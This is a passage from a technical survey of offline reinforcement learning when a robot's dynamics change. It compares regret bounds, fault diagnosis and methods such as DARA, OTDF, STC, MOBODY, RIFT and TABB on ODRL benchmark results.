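Some of this pessimism comes from the bound itself. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) calls the original version "quite loose" and presents one that nobody can tighten further. The derivation above is loose because it keeps charging for new disagreements after the old and new environments have already parted ways. Instead, we can pair the two environments so that they stay together with probability at least 1 − ε at each step, and charge the whole remaining return once, when they first part. This gives

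D ≤ γεR / ( (1−γ)(1 − γ(1−ε)) )

which is about 50 out of 100 for the same numbers. Some changes really do cost that much. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and, after the change, has a 1 per cent chance at each step of falling and earning nothing more. Its value drops from 100 to about 50. If the same 1 per cent leads to a slightly different posture from which the robot walks on equally well, its value doesn't drop at all. Since ε is 0.01 in both cases, no bound based on ε alone can distinguish them.

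Total variation distance is also a poor measure for the jammed ankle because it does not account for how far apart two outcomes are. In a deterministic simulator, an ankle that stops at 50 degrees instead of 50.1 gives ε = 1, the largest possible value.

### When nobody knows how large the change is

Perhaps an algorithm could itself determine how far to trust the old logs. Researchers have mostly studied this question in an easier setting than logs alone, where the learner receives old logs and then acts in the changed environment for K episodes, collecting rewards. Its regret here is the total shortfall over all K episodes. A good learner that ignores the old logs can keep this total to the order of √K.

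*Leveraging (Biased) Information* (Cheung and Lyu, 2024) proved a limit on the use of old data in bandits, where a learner chooses actions but there is no changing state. Old data cannot guarantee an improvement over a standard online algorithm unless the learner knows some limit on the difference between old and new rewards. Zhang and Sinclair (2026) extended this result to a class of MDPs that includes every MDP with finitely many states and actions, by embedding the bandit construction in that class. If an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than √K whenever nothing has changed, there is some changed environment in which its regret is at least of order √K. So without a known limit on the change, no algorithm can gain fully from valid old logs and still guarantee such a gain when the logs may be out of date.

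Suppose a robot will make 10,000 trips and can choose between two routes, A and B, whose old success rates were 0.80 and 0.79. If nothing has changed, the robot can use the old logs to choose A without testing B. But B's rate may have risen to 0.81, and the robot would need thousands of trips on B to tell 0.81 from 0.79. If B has improved and the robot stays on A, it will complete on average 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 fewer successful trips, which is the square root of the total number of trips.

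Old logs may still help despite this result, and using them need not be worse than learning from scratch, since the online learner would have had a regret of order √K anyway. In *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm protects against an unknown change by trying several guesses about its size and favouring those that work best. Its guarantee beats online learning when there are enough old data and the change is small enough relative to K. Otherwise, this protection leaves the guarantee weaker than that of online learning by a factor of H√(SA), where H is the episode length and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. That factor is 160 for the paper's test world, which has 20 steps, 16 states and 4 actions, although actual performance may be much better than the guarantee.

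The problem is much easier when there is a known limit on how much the dynamics have changed. Zhang and Sinclair's algorithm makes one estimate of the dynamics from new data alone and another from all the data, with an extra margin of error for the possible change. It then considers only dynamics consistent with both estimates. In simulations with 100,000 old episodes and 4,000 new ones, it did far better than online learning when the change was small and about as well when the change was large. Another method, which pooled the data as if nothing had changed, did much worse after a large change.

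The limit must be tight, though. In theory, ignoring constant factors, regret over 1,000 new episodes drops from √K to log K if the learner has a million well-spread old episodes and the change is below 0.001 in the paper's measure. *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) also assumes a known limit for each action and calls it "information-theoretically necessary".

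A single limit on the change can still be too crude. If both routes may have changed by up to 0.2, A and B might have fallen to 0.7 and 0.5, leaving A better. Or A might have fallen to 0.7 while B rose to 0.9, making B better. In *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point with problems that share the same old data and the same overall limit. In one problem a fixed action is always best, while in others the learner has to discover the direction of a hidden change. Han, Lin and colleagues propose separate limits for different kinds of change. For instance, an engineer might be sure that the robot's hips still work normally but allow for the ankle having lost up to half its range.

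An agent restricted to logs is worse off than any learner in these papers because it has no new episodes to learn from when it makes a mistake. In the original two-route example, a regret of 0.25 per trip adds up to about 2,500 lost deliveries over 10,000 trips. An online learner's losses over K trips grow only in proportion to √K, which is 100 when K is 10,000.

### Changes that the deployed policy hides

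Some faults leave the deployed policy's trajectories statistically unchanged, so passive post-change logs contain no information about them, however long the engineers wait. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* calls these faults dormant. In the two-route example, the fault is dormant when only B got worse and the robot always takes A.

A dormant fault doesn't lower the current policy's returns, because the trajectories are the same with or without it. It becomes dangerous when adaptation changes the policy. Suppose engineers retrain a robot to put less load on a worn knee, and the new gait bends the ankle further than before. If the ankle has a dormant fault that affects only these larger bends, it will first appear when the robot walks with the new gait.

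The paper's remedy is a small set of test movements, each designed to exercise one component. For each test, a model predicts how a healthy component and one with a known reference fault would respond. The method then measures how far the actual response has moved from the healthy prediction towards the faulty one. For example, suppose the model predicts that a test pulse will turn a healthy joint by 10 degrees and a joint whose motor has 35 per cent of its strength by 3.5 degrees. If the joint turns by 5 degrees, it falls 5 degrees short, which is 77 per cent of the 6.5-degree shortfall expected from the reference fault. The motor has therefore lost about 0.77 × 65 = 50 per cent of its strength.

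After each test, the method updates the probability that each component is faulty. It then picks the next test according to how much it should reduce the expected cost of a wrong diagnosis, relative to the cost of running the test. The paper compares this with picking tests at random from the same set, on six simulated robots with dormant faults:

| Faults detected | Random tests | Chosen tests |
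|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8.5% | 55.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 8.5% | 75.0% |
| Hopper | 88.0% | 98.5% |
| Humanoid | 3.5% | 16.5% |
| Swimmer | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Walker2d | 30.5% | 73.5% |

Targeted tests expose many faults that ordinary operation would never show, but on the humanoid they missed five out of six faults. Other rules for choosing tests found somewhat more faults on the humanoid and Walker2d, though no rule found more than 24 per cent on the humanoid. In a separate experiment that limited the number of tests, the method detected 20 per cent of faults after two tests and 48 per cent after four. Its advantage in later tasks disappeared for mild faults, whose effects are hard to tell from noise. The method assumes that at most one component has failed, which is optimistic for an old machine.

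These tests require new interaction, so they aren't strictly learning from logs. But they are short and engineers can plan them in advance, unlike the hundreds of thousands of steps in online fine-tuning. If a robot runs one every morning as routine maintenance, its ordinary logs will already include the results.

### The assumption that each method adds

The logs leave several possibilities open, so every method needs an assumption to narrow them down. The two routes show what each assumption means in the five information situations described earlier.

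| Records | Assumption | In the two-route example |
|---|---|---|
| Many old logs and a few post-change logs | Much of the old dynamics still holds, and the new logs cover the differences that affect the choice of action | The robot has made a few trips on B since the change |
| Logs from several past dynamics | The present dynamics resemble some in the logs, and recent experience is enough to recognise them | All three cases have occurred before, and recent trips show which one applies now |
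| Time-ordered logs | The past pattern of change continues | B has become 0.05 less reliable each month and will go on doing so |
| Pre-change logs only | The true dynamics belong to the uncertainty set | One of the three listed cases is correct |
| A deployment stream without rewards | The observations reveal the change, and correcting for it also improves the return | The robot can see that a gate on A is shut, although nobody records whether it delivered |

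Most of these methods also assume that the logs include everything that influenced both the choice of action and its result. Suppose a human operator sent the robot along route A on dry days and route B on wet days, and the logs don't record the weather. Route A succeeds 90 per cent of the time when it's dry and 50 per cent when it's wet, while B succeeds 95 per cent of the time when it's dry and 70 per cent when it's wet. The logs show a success rate of 90 per cent for A and 70 per cent for B, even though B is better in any weather.

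Fu, Qi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* that logs of this kind do not determine the effects of actions, even if the environment never changes. Their solution requires another recorded variable that influences the operator's action but affects the result only through that action. A random rota that sometimes decided the route would qualify. Without such a variable, a switch to an operator with different habits could be mistaken for a change in the dynamics.

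Logs collected after the change can disprove some of these assumptions, but they seldom confirm them. If only 30 of 100 new trips on A succeed, the engineers were wrong to assume that neither success rate had moved by more than 0.05. If 90 succeed, the engineers may be right, but B's success rate could still have fallen to 0.2.

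## How can a few post-change logs be combined with many old ones?

An engineer could pool the old and new logs and run an ordinary offline algorithm on them. With a million old transitions and 5,000 new ones, a random training batch of 256 would then contain about one new transition. Drawing half of every batch from the new logs fixes this imbalance, but the same command can still have different outcomes in the two halves. In the earlier example, a command that used to lead to a state worth 100 now leads to one worth 20. A network trained equally often on both versions learns a value of 60, which is wrong for both environments.

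Some methods for off-dynamics offline RL therefore lower the reward r recorded in old transitions. Others discard some old transitions or give them less weight, and one rewrites the action a. Still others use the old logs to help generate extra transitions for the new environment. All of them rely on the same few thousand post-change transitions for information about the new dynamics. Each also assumes that the two environments still have something in common, and that assumption largely determines which faults the method can handle.

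### Lowering the rewards of outdated transitions

DARA, the method of Liu and colleagues, keeps every old transition but lowers its reward if the new dynamics would make it less likely. The correction is

Δ(s,a,s′) = log [ P_new(s′|s,a) / P_old(s′|s,a) ]

and the reward becomes r + ηΔ, where η is a positive weight. Suppose a next state had probability 0.8 before the change and has probability 0.2 now. Then Δ = log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39, and with η = 0.1 the reward falls by 0.14. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward stays the same.

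The formula comes from treating control as a problem of inference, in which a trajectory counts as a success with a probability proportional to exp(Σr/η). Leaving out discounting, the derivation is

log E_new[ exp(Σ r/η) ] = log E_old[ exp(Σ r/η) × Π P_new/P_old ] ≥ E_old[ Σ (r/η + Δ) ]

The equality reweights trajectories from the old environment to match how often they would occur in the new one. The policy and the starting states are the same in both, so only the ratio of the dynamics remains. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Multiplying the right-hand side by η gives the sum of r + ηΔ. High corrected rewards under the old dynamics therefore guarantee a policy a minimum on this measure of success under the new ones. However, if the policy relies on a transition that has become impossible, Δ is minus infinity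 and the bound guarantees nothing.

Nobody knows P_old or P_new, but two classifiers are enough to estimate their ratio. A transition classifier looks at (s, a, s′) and estimates the probability that it came from the new logs. An action classifier does the same from (s, a) alone. By Bayes' rule,

p(new|s,a,s′) / p(old|s,a,s′) = [ P_new(s′|s,a) / P_old(s′|s,a) ] × [ p(new|s,a) / p(old|s,a) ]

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

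Δ = log [ p(new|s,a,s′) / p(old|s,a,s′) ] − log [ p(new|s,a) / p(old|s,a) ]

The subtraction separates a change in the dynamics from a change in behaviour. Suppose the transition classifier gives a probability of 0.2 for "new" and 0.8 for "old". If the robot gives this command equally often in both sets of logs, the action classifier's term is zero and Δ is −1.39. If the only change is that the robot gives the command less often, the action classifier also returns 0.2 and 0.8, the two terms cancel, and the reward stays the same.

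Liu and colleagues examined the correction on a simulated ant with one hind-leg joint restricted from about 30 degrees either side of centre to about 15. The correction penalised old transitions that ended beyond the new limit and slightly rewarded those that ended within it. Because DARA changes only the rewards in the old logs, the new logs don't need to contain rewards. The researchers relied on this with a real four-legged robot, which could not measure the position its reward depended on.

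The penalty does not correct the next state, though. Liu and colleagues clip the correction at ±10, so with η = 0.1 the reward can fall by at most 1. In the example with state values of 100 and 20, the Bellman target is 79 too high, and one penalty hardly changes it. The method works better when a policy incurs the penalty repeatedly, as a gait would if it overextended the ankle at every stride. A larger η would help with isolated transitions but would also magnify the classifiers' mistakes.

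Such mistakes become likely when new data are scarce. Liu and colleagues trained their classifiers on a tenth of standard datasets, or about 100,000 new transitions where the full set has a million. With only 5,000, the transition classifier can memorise the new examples and label everything else "old". For a perfectly valid old transition, it might put the probability of "new" at 0.01, while the action classifier puts it at 0.2. Then

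Δ = log(0.01/0.99) − log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −4.60 + 1.39 = −3.21

and the valid transition loses 0.32, more than twice the penalty for the doubtful one above. Yan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction*, suspect that unreliable classifiers are why DARA improves little on simple pooling when there are 5,000 new transitions.

Even with perfect classifiers, DARA assumes that the transitions common to both environments are enough to build a good policy. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) object in *MOBODY* that after a large change the best behaviour may depend on transitions the two environments don't share. A robot with a jammed ankle might walk best by leaning on the stop at 50 degrees. The healthy robot never walked this way, and penalising its other movements won't teach a policy to do so.

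SRPO also adjusts rewards, but it compares the states that policies visit rather than single transitions. According to Guo and colleagues, it assumes that the best policies under different dynamics visit similar states. This is plausible for a robot that should stay upright whether its motors are strong or weak, even if it needs different commands, but less so for the jammed ankle, where the best posture may have changed. Guo and colleagues found that SRPO did very well on a few tasks and badly on many others, as one would expect from this assumption.

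### Choosing which old transitions to keep

Another approach is to leave the old transitions unchanged and train only on those that resemble the new ones. In *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation with Optimal Transport and Dataset Constraint*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2025) do this without training a classifier, because they expect a neural network to overfit on so few new transitions. Their method, OTDF, uses optimal transport, which matches two collections of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible.

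OTDF writes each transition as one long vector u, made by joining s, a and s′. The cost C(u,u′) of matching an old transition to a new one is the distance between their vectors, for example the ordinary Euclidean distance. A transport plan μ specifies how much of each old transition's weight goes to each new transition. Every old transition has the same weight to give away, and every new one must receive the same amount. OTDF finds the plan μ* with the lowest total cost and scores each old transition by

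d(u) = −Σ C(u,u′) μ*(u,u′)

where the sum runs over the new transitions. A score near zero means a close match.

As a small example, we can compare transitions by the ankle's final angle alone. Four old transitions end at 46, 47, 51 and 60 degrees, and two new ones end at 46 and 50. Each old transition starts with a quarter of the total weight, and each new one receives half. The plan with the smallest total weighted distance sends the old 46 and 47 to the new 46, and the old 51 and 60 to the new 50. The distances are 0, 1, 1 and 10, and multiplying them by −1/4 gives scores of 0, −0.25, −0.25 and −2.5.

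In each training batch, OTDF rescales the old transitions' scores to run from −1 to 0 and drops a fixed share of the transitions with the lowest scores. It gives each remaining transition a weight equal to the exponential of its rescaled score. In the example, the rescaled scores are 0, −0.1, −0.1 and −1. If OTDF keeps three of the four transitions, it drops the 60-degree one and gives the others weights of 1, 0.90 and 0.90.

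The exact calculation is large because a million old transitions and 5,000 new ones form five billion pairs. Lyu and colleagues solve an approximate version on graphics processors in under five minutes, and need to do this only once, before training.

The scores are only relative, however. The filter keeps the same share of each batch even when every old transition is badly out of date, and the rescaling gives each remaining transition a weight of at least e⁻¹, or about 0.37.

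OTDF also compares whole transitions, whereas DARA's action classifier removes differences that come from the state or the command. If the robot walked only in a straight line for its 100 seconds of new logs, old transitions from turns will get low scores, although turning may work exactly as before. A change in the dynamics may also barely affect the score, because an ankle that ends at 52 degrees instead of 50 makes little difference to a vector with dozens of entries. OTDF therefore works best when the new logs cover the relevant situations and the distance reflects physically important differences.

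Filtering alone would leave the policy close to the behaviour in the old logs. Lyu and colleagues derive a bound on how much the policy's return can differ between the old data and the new environment. It grows with the mismatch in dynamics and with the policy's distance from the behaviour policies of both datasets. They therefore add a penalty to the policy's training loss:

−β E[ log π_b(π(s)|s) ]

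Here π_b is the behaviour policy that recorded the new logs, and the penalty is large when the learned policy chooses an action that π_b would rarely take. A generative network trained on the new state–action pairs estimates π_b. For each action the learned policy proposes, the network generates ten similar actions of the kind found in the new logs, and the penalty depends on how close the proposed action is to them.

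This constraint discourages the policy from commanding 60 degrees if the robot has stopped doing so. But if the new logs came from an unadapted, limping controller, the constraint also pushes the policy towards limping. It helps most when those logs already contain some good behaviour.

Three other methods select transitions differently. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Long, 2026) describes one of them, BOSA, as guarding against both actions that the logs do not support and next states that the new dynamics would not produce. BOSA needs a model of the new dynamics to recognise such next states, and Guo and colleagues point out that 5,000 transitions are too few to learn an accurate one. If the model is wrong about a posture, BOSA may exclude good transitions or include bad ones.

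IGDF uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give high scores to pairs that belong together and low scores to pairs that don't. Here, each pair is a state and action (s, a) and a next state s′. With the jammed ankle, a command of 60 degrees from 49 belongs with an ankle that ends at 50, and an ending of 52 comes only from the old logs. IGDF keeps the old transitions with the highest scores. Because its score measures whether s′ follows from (s, a), it reflects the dynamics more directly than OTDF's distance does. However, the network has to learn this from the same few new transitions that cause trouble for DARA's classifiers.

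LoDADA groups similar transitions into local clusters and estimates the change in dynamics for each cluster. This suits a fault that affects only some movements. The robot could keep its old transitions from standing and crouching, for example, and drop those in which the ankle bends furthest. Averaging over a cluster is also less noisy than scoring transitions one at a time. But 5,000 new transitions spread over 50 clusters leave only 100 per cluster on average, and probably far fewer in the rare ones. The method also assumes that the change is roughly uniform within each cluster. A cluster with ankle angles from 45 to 55 degrees would break that assumption, because the ankle jams at 50.

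### Rewriting the old actions

Selection discards experience that might be easy to repair. Suppose a motor has lost half its strength. In an old transition, a command of 10 units turned the joint by 5 degrees, but the same command now turns it by only 2.5. Changing the recorded command to 20 would make the transition correct again.

Yan and colleagues make this kind of repair with Selective Transition Correction (STC). They train an inverse model on the new logs to predict the action that leads from s to s′. For each old transition, the model supplies a new action â, while s and s′ stay the same.

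The reward may also need adjusting, for instance because a stronger command uses more energy. A reward model fitted to the new logs shows how the reward changes with the action, and STC applies part of that change to the recorded reward:

r̂ = r + α ∇ₐr(s,a) · (â − a)

The method uses α = 0.5 and normalises and clips the gradient ∇ₐr to avoid extreme corrections. Starting from the recorded reward is safer than using the reward model to predict a new one from scratch, because the model may be unreliable for actions absent from its training data.

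The inverse model always returns some action, whether or not it makes sense. STC therefore trains a forward model as well, which predicts the movement s′ − s from s and a under the new dynamics. It compares the model's squared error for the original action with its error for the corrected one, and accepts the correction if

error(â) < λ × error(a)

For the weak motor, the forward model predicts that a command of 10 will turn the joint by 2.5 degrees. The logged turn is 5 degrees, so the squared error is 6.25. If the model predicts 4.8 degrees for a command of 20, the squared error is only 0.04, and STC accepts the correction.

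The jammed ankle is a harder case. An old transition moved the ankle from 49 degrees to 52, which no command can do now. For the original command and any stronger one, the forward model predicts a movement of 1 degree, to the stop at 50, so the original and corrected commands both have an error of (3 − 1)² = 4. With λ = 1, STC rejects the correction but keeps the original transition in the training data. Yan and colleagues keep such transitions deliberately because they expect them to contain some behaviour that is still useful. With λ = 5, the other value they use, STC accepts the correction, and would accept one with almost five times the original's error. Either way, the policy still trains on a movement that the robot can no longer make.

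STC thus assumes that the new robot can still make the old movements if it gets the right commands. This is reasonable for a weaker motor or a moderately heavier load, as long as the required command is within the motor's limits. The assumption fails when the changed robot can no longer reach some next states. The two models also learn from the same 5,000 transitions, so they may be wrong about the same unfamiliar postures, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that a correction is right.

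Yan and colleagues plotted the actions for two simulated robots and found that correcting them brought their distribution much closer to that of the actions in the new logs. That is encouraging, but a model trained to reproduce the new actions would tend to match their distribution even if it assigned some of them to the wrong movements.

### Generating new transitions

MOBODY, the method of Guo and colleagues, learns a model of the new dynamics and trains the policy in it. A model trained only on the new logs has too little data, while one trained on pooled logs mostly learns the old dynamics. MOBODY therefore splits the model into parts that both environments share and one part that differs between them. The split is based on an idea similar to STC's, that the old and new robots may need different actions to make the same movement.

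A shared encoder E turns the state into a vector z = E(s). Each environment has its own action encoder, A_old or A_new, which represents what an action does in that state. A shared network T then turns the result into a prediction of the next state:

old environment: ŝ′ = T( z + A_old(z,a) )

new environment: ŝ′ = T( z + A_new(z,a) )

With the weakened motor, A_new can learn to represent a command of 20 the way A_old represents a command of 10. T has already learned from a million old transitions what happens when the joint turns by 5 degrees, so it doesn't have to relearn this.

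Training combines three objectives. The model should predict s′ accurately in both environments. The vector z + A(z,a) should be close to E(s′), the vector for the actual next state. And if the action's contribution is zero, T should return the original state s, which forces E and T to preserve the information in s.

After this training, the policy chooses actions from logged states, and the model predicts the next states. A separate network predicts the reward from s, a and s′, and it can learn from both sets of logs because the reward function has not changed. MOBODY subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward where the dynamics model is uncertain, as in ordinary model-based offline RL. It then trains the policy on these simulated transitions, the new logs, and the old logs, after correcting the old logs' rewards with DARA's formula. To discourage unfamiliar actions, MOBODY also trains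 the policy to imitate logged actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated value in the new environment.

This design suits changes in how actions take effect, such as weaker motors. It is less suited to changed gravity. A robot in mid-air keeps falling whatever it does, but the model has to return the same state when the action's contribution is zero. The action encoder must therefore account for the fall as well, and A_new has to learn the new rate of falling from the few new transitions. This is possible in principle because A_new also receives the state, but the old logs help less than they do with a weak motor. The simulated transitions can also be wrong in postures that the new logs don't cover, and the uncertainty penalty protects the policy only if the model's estimated uncertainty is high there.

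Won and colleagues avoid modelling the new dynamics directly. Their method, RIFT, learns from the old logs how a high-reward transition differs from a low-reward one, and then applies the difference to transitions from the new environment. In a walking dataset, for example, two steps may cover the same distance while one wastes much less energy. The difference between them may be useful for the changed robot even if neither step is possible for it. RIFT works as follows:

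1. Label the lowest and highest fifth of transitions by immediate reward, separately for the old and new logs.
2. Train one network on both sets of logs to compress each transition (s, a, s′) into a short vector and to reconstruct the transition from that vector. The training encourages low-reward transitions to centre on −1.4 along one coordinate of the vector and high-reward ones on +1.4.
3. Attach the reward to each vector, and shift and rescale the old vectors so that their averages and spread match those of the new ones.
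4. Pair low-reward old vectors with similar high-reward ones by optimal transport, and record the difference within each pair.
5. Fit a simple rule to these differences, δ(u) = Wu + b, where u is the vector with its reward, W is a matrix and b is a fixed shift.
6. Add δ(u) to each low-reward vector from the new logs, and reconstruct a transition from the result.

With 5,000 new transitions, the lowest fifth contains 1,000, so RIFT adds at most 1,000 synthetic transitions. IQL then trains the policy on the enlarged dataset. The rule in step 5 is deliberately simple because RIFT has to apply it with very little data from the new environment.

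RIFT assumes that the same kind of change improves behaviour in both environments. Suppose the healthy robot's best steps differed from its worst mainly in pushing off with the ankle bent to 60 degrees. Adding that difference to a step with a jammed ankle would produce a transition that cannot happen. Won and colleagues acknowledge that RIFT can't detect such a failure when the dynamics have changed a lot. It also performed worse than its own baseline when they reduced the new logs to 500 transitions. Using immediate reward is also risky because a lunge may score well for one step but cause a fall ten steps later. IQL can correct for this only if the logs include the later fall.

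To check the synthetic transitions, the researchers replayed them in the simulator with the changed dynamics. The reward labels were fairly accurate, with errors between 5 and 19 per cent of the gap between the low and high groups. The accuracy of the next states varied by task and did not consistently correspond to the performance of the resulting policies. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training the policy on better actions rather than from representing the new dynamics correctly.

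### When to reuse and when to generate

Old transitions are real but may be out of date, while generated ones aim at the new dynamics but may be inaccurate. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Support Realignment for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put both errors into one bound. Suppose a share λ of the transitions follows the old dynamics and the rest follows a learned model of the new ones. A policy's return under this mixture can exceed its return in the new environment by at most

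2γR/(1−γ)² × [ λ × (old dynamics' error) + (1−λ) × (model's error) ]

where R is the largest possible reward and each error is the average total variation distance from the new dynamics. If the old dynamics are off by 0.3 and the model by 0.1, for instance, generated data are the better choice.

If the errors are fixed, the formula always favours using only one kind of data. Mixing makes sense because the errors depend on which transitions an engineer uses. The old transitions nearest to the new logs may be off by only 0.05, and the model becomes less accurate farther from its training data. The factor of 1/(1−γ)² makes the bound as loose as the original simulation lemma, so the bound is better for comparing the two sources of error than for predicting returns.

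Kim and colleagues use this reasoning in a method that takes only states from the old logs when the change is large. One generative network learns which states are plausible from the new logs and the nearest part of the old ones. A second network, trained only on the new logs, generates a next state for each state the first produces. An inverse model then infers the action, and a reward model predicts the reward. The old logs can therefore contribute postures missing from the new ones without contributing outdated next states. The changed robot may still be unable to reach some of these postures, and the predicted next state is less reliable the further a posture is from the new data.

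### Judging transitions by their value

The selection methods above mostly choose old transitions by how closely they resemble new ones. Liu and Long argue that this can be misleading, because small differences may have large consequences. In their example, a jumping robot lifts its leg to 45 degrees in both environments. It lands safely when its upper body is light, but falls a few steps later when its upper body is heavy. The two leg-lifting transitions are almost identical, but the one with the heavy body leads to a much lower return.

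Their method, Target-Aligned Bellman Backup (TABB), compares Bellman targets instead. It trains a value function V on the new logs alone, along with a predictor of what the new dynamics would do. For an old transition (s, a, r, s′), the predictor supplies the reward r̂ and next state ŝ′ to expect from the same state and action now. The mismatch is

M = | (r + γV(s′)) − (r̂ + γV(ŝ′)) |

and the transition's weight is exp(−M), divided by the sum of these terms over the old transitions in the batch.

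Suppose the rewards agree and γ is 0.99. In one old transition, the ankle ends 8 degrees away from the prediction, but both next states are worth about 50 and M is 0.2. The weight is e⁻⁰·², or 0.82, before division by the sum. In another, the ankle is off by only 2 degrees, but the recorded next state is worth 100 and the predicted one 20, so M is 79 and the weight is practically zero. A filter based on distance would have ranked the second transition higher.

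To get a usable predictor from so little data, Liu and Long first train it on both sets of logs, together with the networks that encode states and actions. They then freeze the encoders and continue training the predictor on the new logs only. This assumes that both environments share a representation of states and actions and that brief further training is enough to capture the new dynamics.

Despite its name, TABB keeps an old transition's reward and next state when training Q, but it changes the transition's weight and uses a V that comes from the new logs. The policy learns by imitating the better actions in the new logs and is not trained directly on old transitions. When Liu and Long also trained the policy on old transitions, performance fell sharply on three of four tasks. On HalfCheetah with restricted joints, the normalised score dropped from about 42 to 9.

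The old logs can therefore help TABB rank the actions in the new logs, but the policy is unlikely to choose an action that the new logs don't contain. In the two-route example, if the delivery robot has only taken route A since the change, the policy will keep choosing that route. The method suits cases where the new logs are few but varied, or come from a good controller.

Liu and Long prove that the true mismatch is at most M + (1 + γL)ε, where ε bounds the predictor's error and L measures how steeply V changes between nearby states. For γ = 0.99, L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the extra term is about 1.1. Nobody knows ε, and it is probably largest where the new logs have no examples. The formula for the weights also has no scaling factor, so the weights depend on the units of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 would turn a mismatch of 0.2 into 2 and reduce e⁻ᴹ from 0.82 to 0.14.

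Another experiment tested the mismatch directly by taking 10,000 old transitions from each of two tasks and running the same actions from the same states in the changed simulator. The true difference in Bellman targets rose with TABB's estimate on both tasks. It did not rise consistently with OTDF's distance, and on one task it fell as the distance grew. The comparison somewhat favours TABB because it measures the quantity TABB tries to estimate, but it still supports the argument that similar transitions can have quite different values.

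### Settings that depend on the new environment

Each method has settings that control how much it relies on the old logs. These are the weight η in DARA, the share of transitions to keep and the constraint strength β in OTDF, and the threshold λ for accepting corrections in STC. The best setting depends on how the environment has changed, which the engineer is still trying to find out. Yan and colleagues, for instance, found that the best threshold varied by task.

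Researchers can make these choices easily when they have a simulator of the changed environment. Won and colleagues tried two proportions of old data for each task, half of every batch or none, and reported whichever gave the higher return in the new environment. They did the same for their own baseline, so that comparison is fair. But an engineer with only logs can't run both policies on the damaged robot and keep the better one, so they would have to choose the proportion in advance or estimate the returns from the logs.

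## How much do post-change logs help in experiments?

In simulation, 5,000 transitions from the changed environment help a lot. On eight standard walking tasks, an ordinary offline algorithm trained on those transitions alone scored higher on average than most methods that combine them with a million transitions from before the change. The newest method, RIFT, scores higher still, but its advantage shrinks by more than half when the baseline gets the same tuning.

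### The ODRL benchmark

Most of the evidence comes from ODRL, the collection of test tasks that Lyu and colleagues released in 2024. Before then, researchers often built their own changed environments, which made results hard to compare. The walking tasks use four simulated robots: the four-legged ant, the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the one-legged Hopper. Each robot faces four kinds of change:

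| Change | What differs | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | All friction forces | 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times normal |
| Gravity | The strength of gravity, but not its direction | 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times normal |
| Joint range | How far a joint can turn | Easy, medium or hard, for two choices of joint |
| Body shape | The size of a limb or the torso | Easy, medium or hard, for two choices of body part |

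Each robot has 20 tasks, for a total of 80. Another 18 tasks put the ant in a maze with a changed layout, and 24 use a robotic hand whose fingers have become stiffer or shorter. The walking tasks provide about a million transitions from before the change and 5,000 from after it, while the maze tasks provide 10,000 from after it.

Results appear as normalised scores, which rescale the return J that a policy earns in the changed environment:

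score = 100 × (J − J_random) / (J_expert − J_random)

For Hopper, Yan and colleagues list a random return of about −26 and an expert return of 3,234, so a score of 60 means a return of about 1,930. They list the same two numbers for Hopper under changed gravity, friction and body shape. A score of 100 is therefore probably not the best possible result in each changed environment, and averages across tasks are only a rough summary.

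### What the first tests found

Lyu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that no method did best on every kind of change. In their main test, agents practised for a million steps in the old environment and 100,000 in the new one. PAR, which penalises old transitions that don't fit a representation learned from new ones, did best on the walking tasks but failed with the robotic hand. DARC, the online predecessor of DARA, was among the best with the hand but did poorly on some walking tasks. No method achieved meaningful returns in the mazes.

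SAC, a standard online algorithm, did surprisingly well on many tasks when it trained on pooled old and new experience, with no correction for the change. The severity of the change also didn't reliably predict how hard the task was. For example, almost every method did well on the ant with the most restricted ankles.

A policy's score in the old environment did not reliably predict its score in the new one. On the ant with halved friction, a method called VGDF did well after the change but poorly before it, while DARC did the opposite. So an engineer can't safely choose between adapted policies by testing them in a simulator of the undamaged robot.

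These findings come mainly from experiments in which the agent could still practise in at least one of the environments. Lyu and colleagues ran a smaller test with logs alone, on two ant tasks with changed friction and two Walker2d tasks with a restricted foot joint. Pooling the logs and running an ordinary offline algorithm again sometimes beat both DARA and BOSA. They mostly used one group of settings for each method, which may explain some of the poor scores.

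### A larger comparison with logs alone

In November 2026, Won and colleagues compared RIFT with seven alternatives on 24 settings. They tested each of four robots under two separate changes, halved gravity and an altered body part, such as a Hopper foot 40 per cent smaller. For each of these eight changes, they used three sets of old logs of differing quality. The new logs always came from a policy of medium skill.

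The table gives average scores over these settings and over 12 others with halved friction. The friction settings vary the quality of the new logs instead of the old ones.

| Method | Use of the old logs | Gravity and body shape | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Pools them with the new logs | 28 | 53 |
| DARA | Lowers rewards of outdated transitions | 28 | 53 |
| BOSA | Excludes unsupported actions and next states | 23 | 52 |
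| SRPO | Adjusts rewards by the states visited | 28 | 52 |
| IGDF | Selects transitions with a contrastive score | 28 | 53 |
| OTDF | Selects transitions by optimal transport | 34 | 53 |
| STC | Rewrites actions | 44 | 56 |
| RIFT | Learns how to improve new transitions | 55 | 59 |

Four of the methods designed for changed dynamics did no better than pooling on the gravity and body-shape tasks. All eight methods scored within seven points of each other when friction was halved. Yan and colleagues suggest that this change may be small, which would leave little for an adaptation method to correct.

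RIFT had the highest average in 16 of the 24 gravity and body-shape settings, including all 12 with HalfCheetah or Hopper. The eight it lost were all on the ant or Walker2d, mostly to STC and mostly by a few points. Its largest deficit was 16 points, on Walker2d with altered legs and old logs of mixed quality. The six settings with an altered HalfCheetah or Hopper body account for 72 per cent of RIFT's lead over STC.

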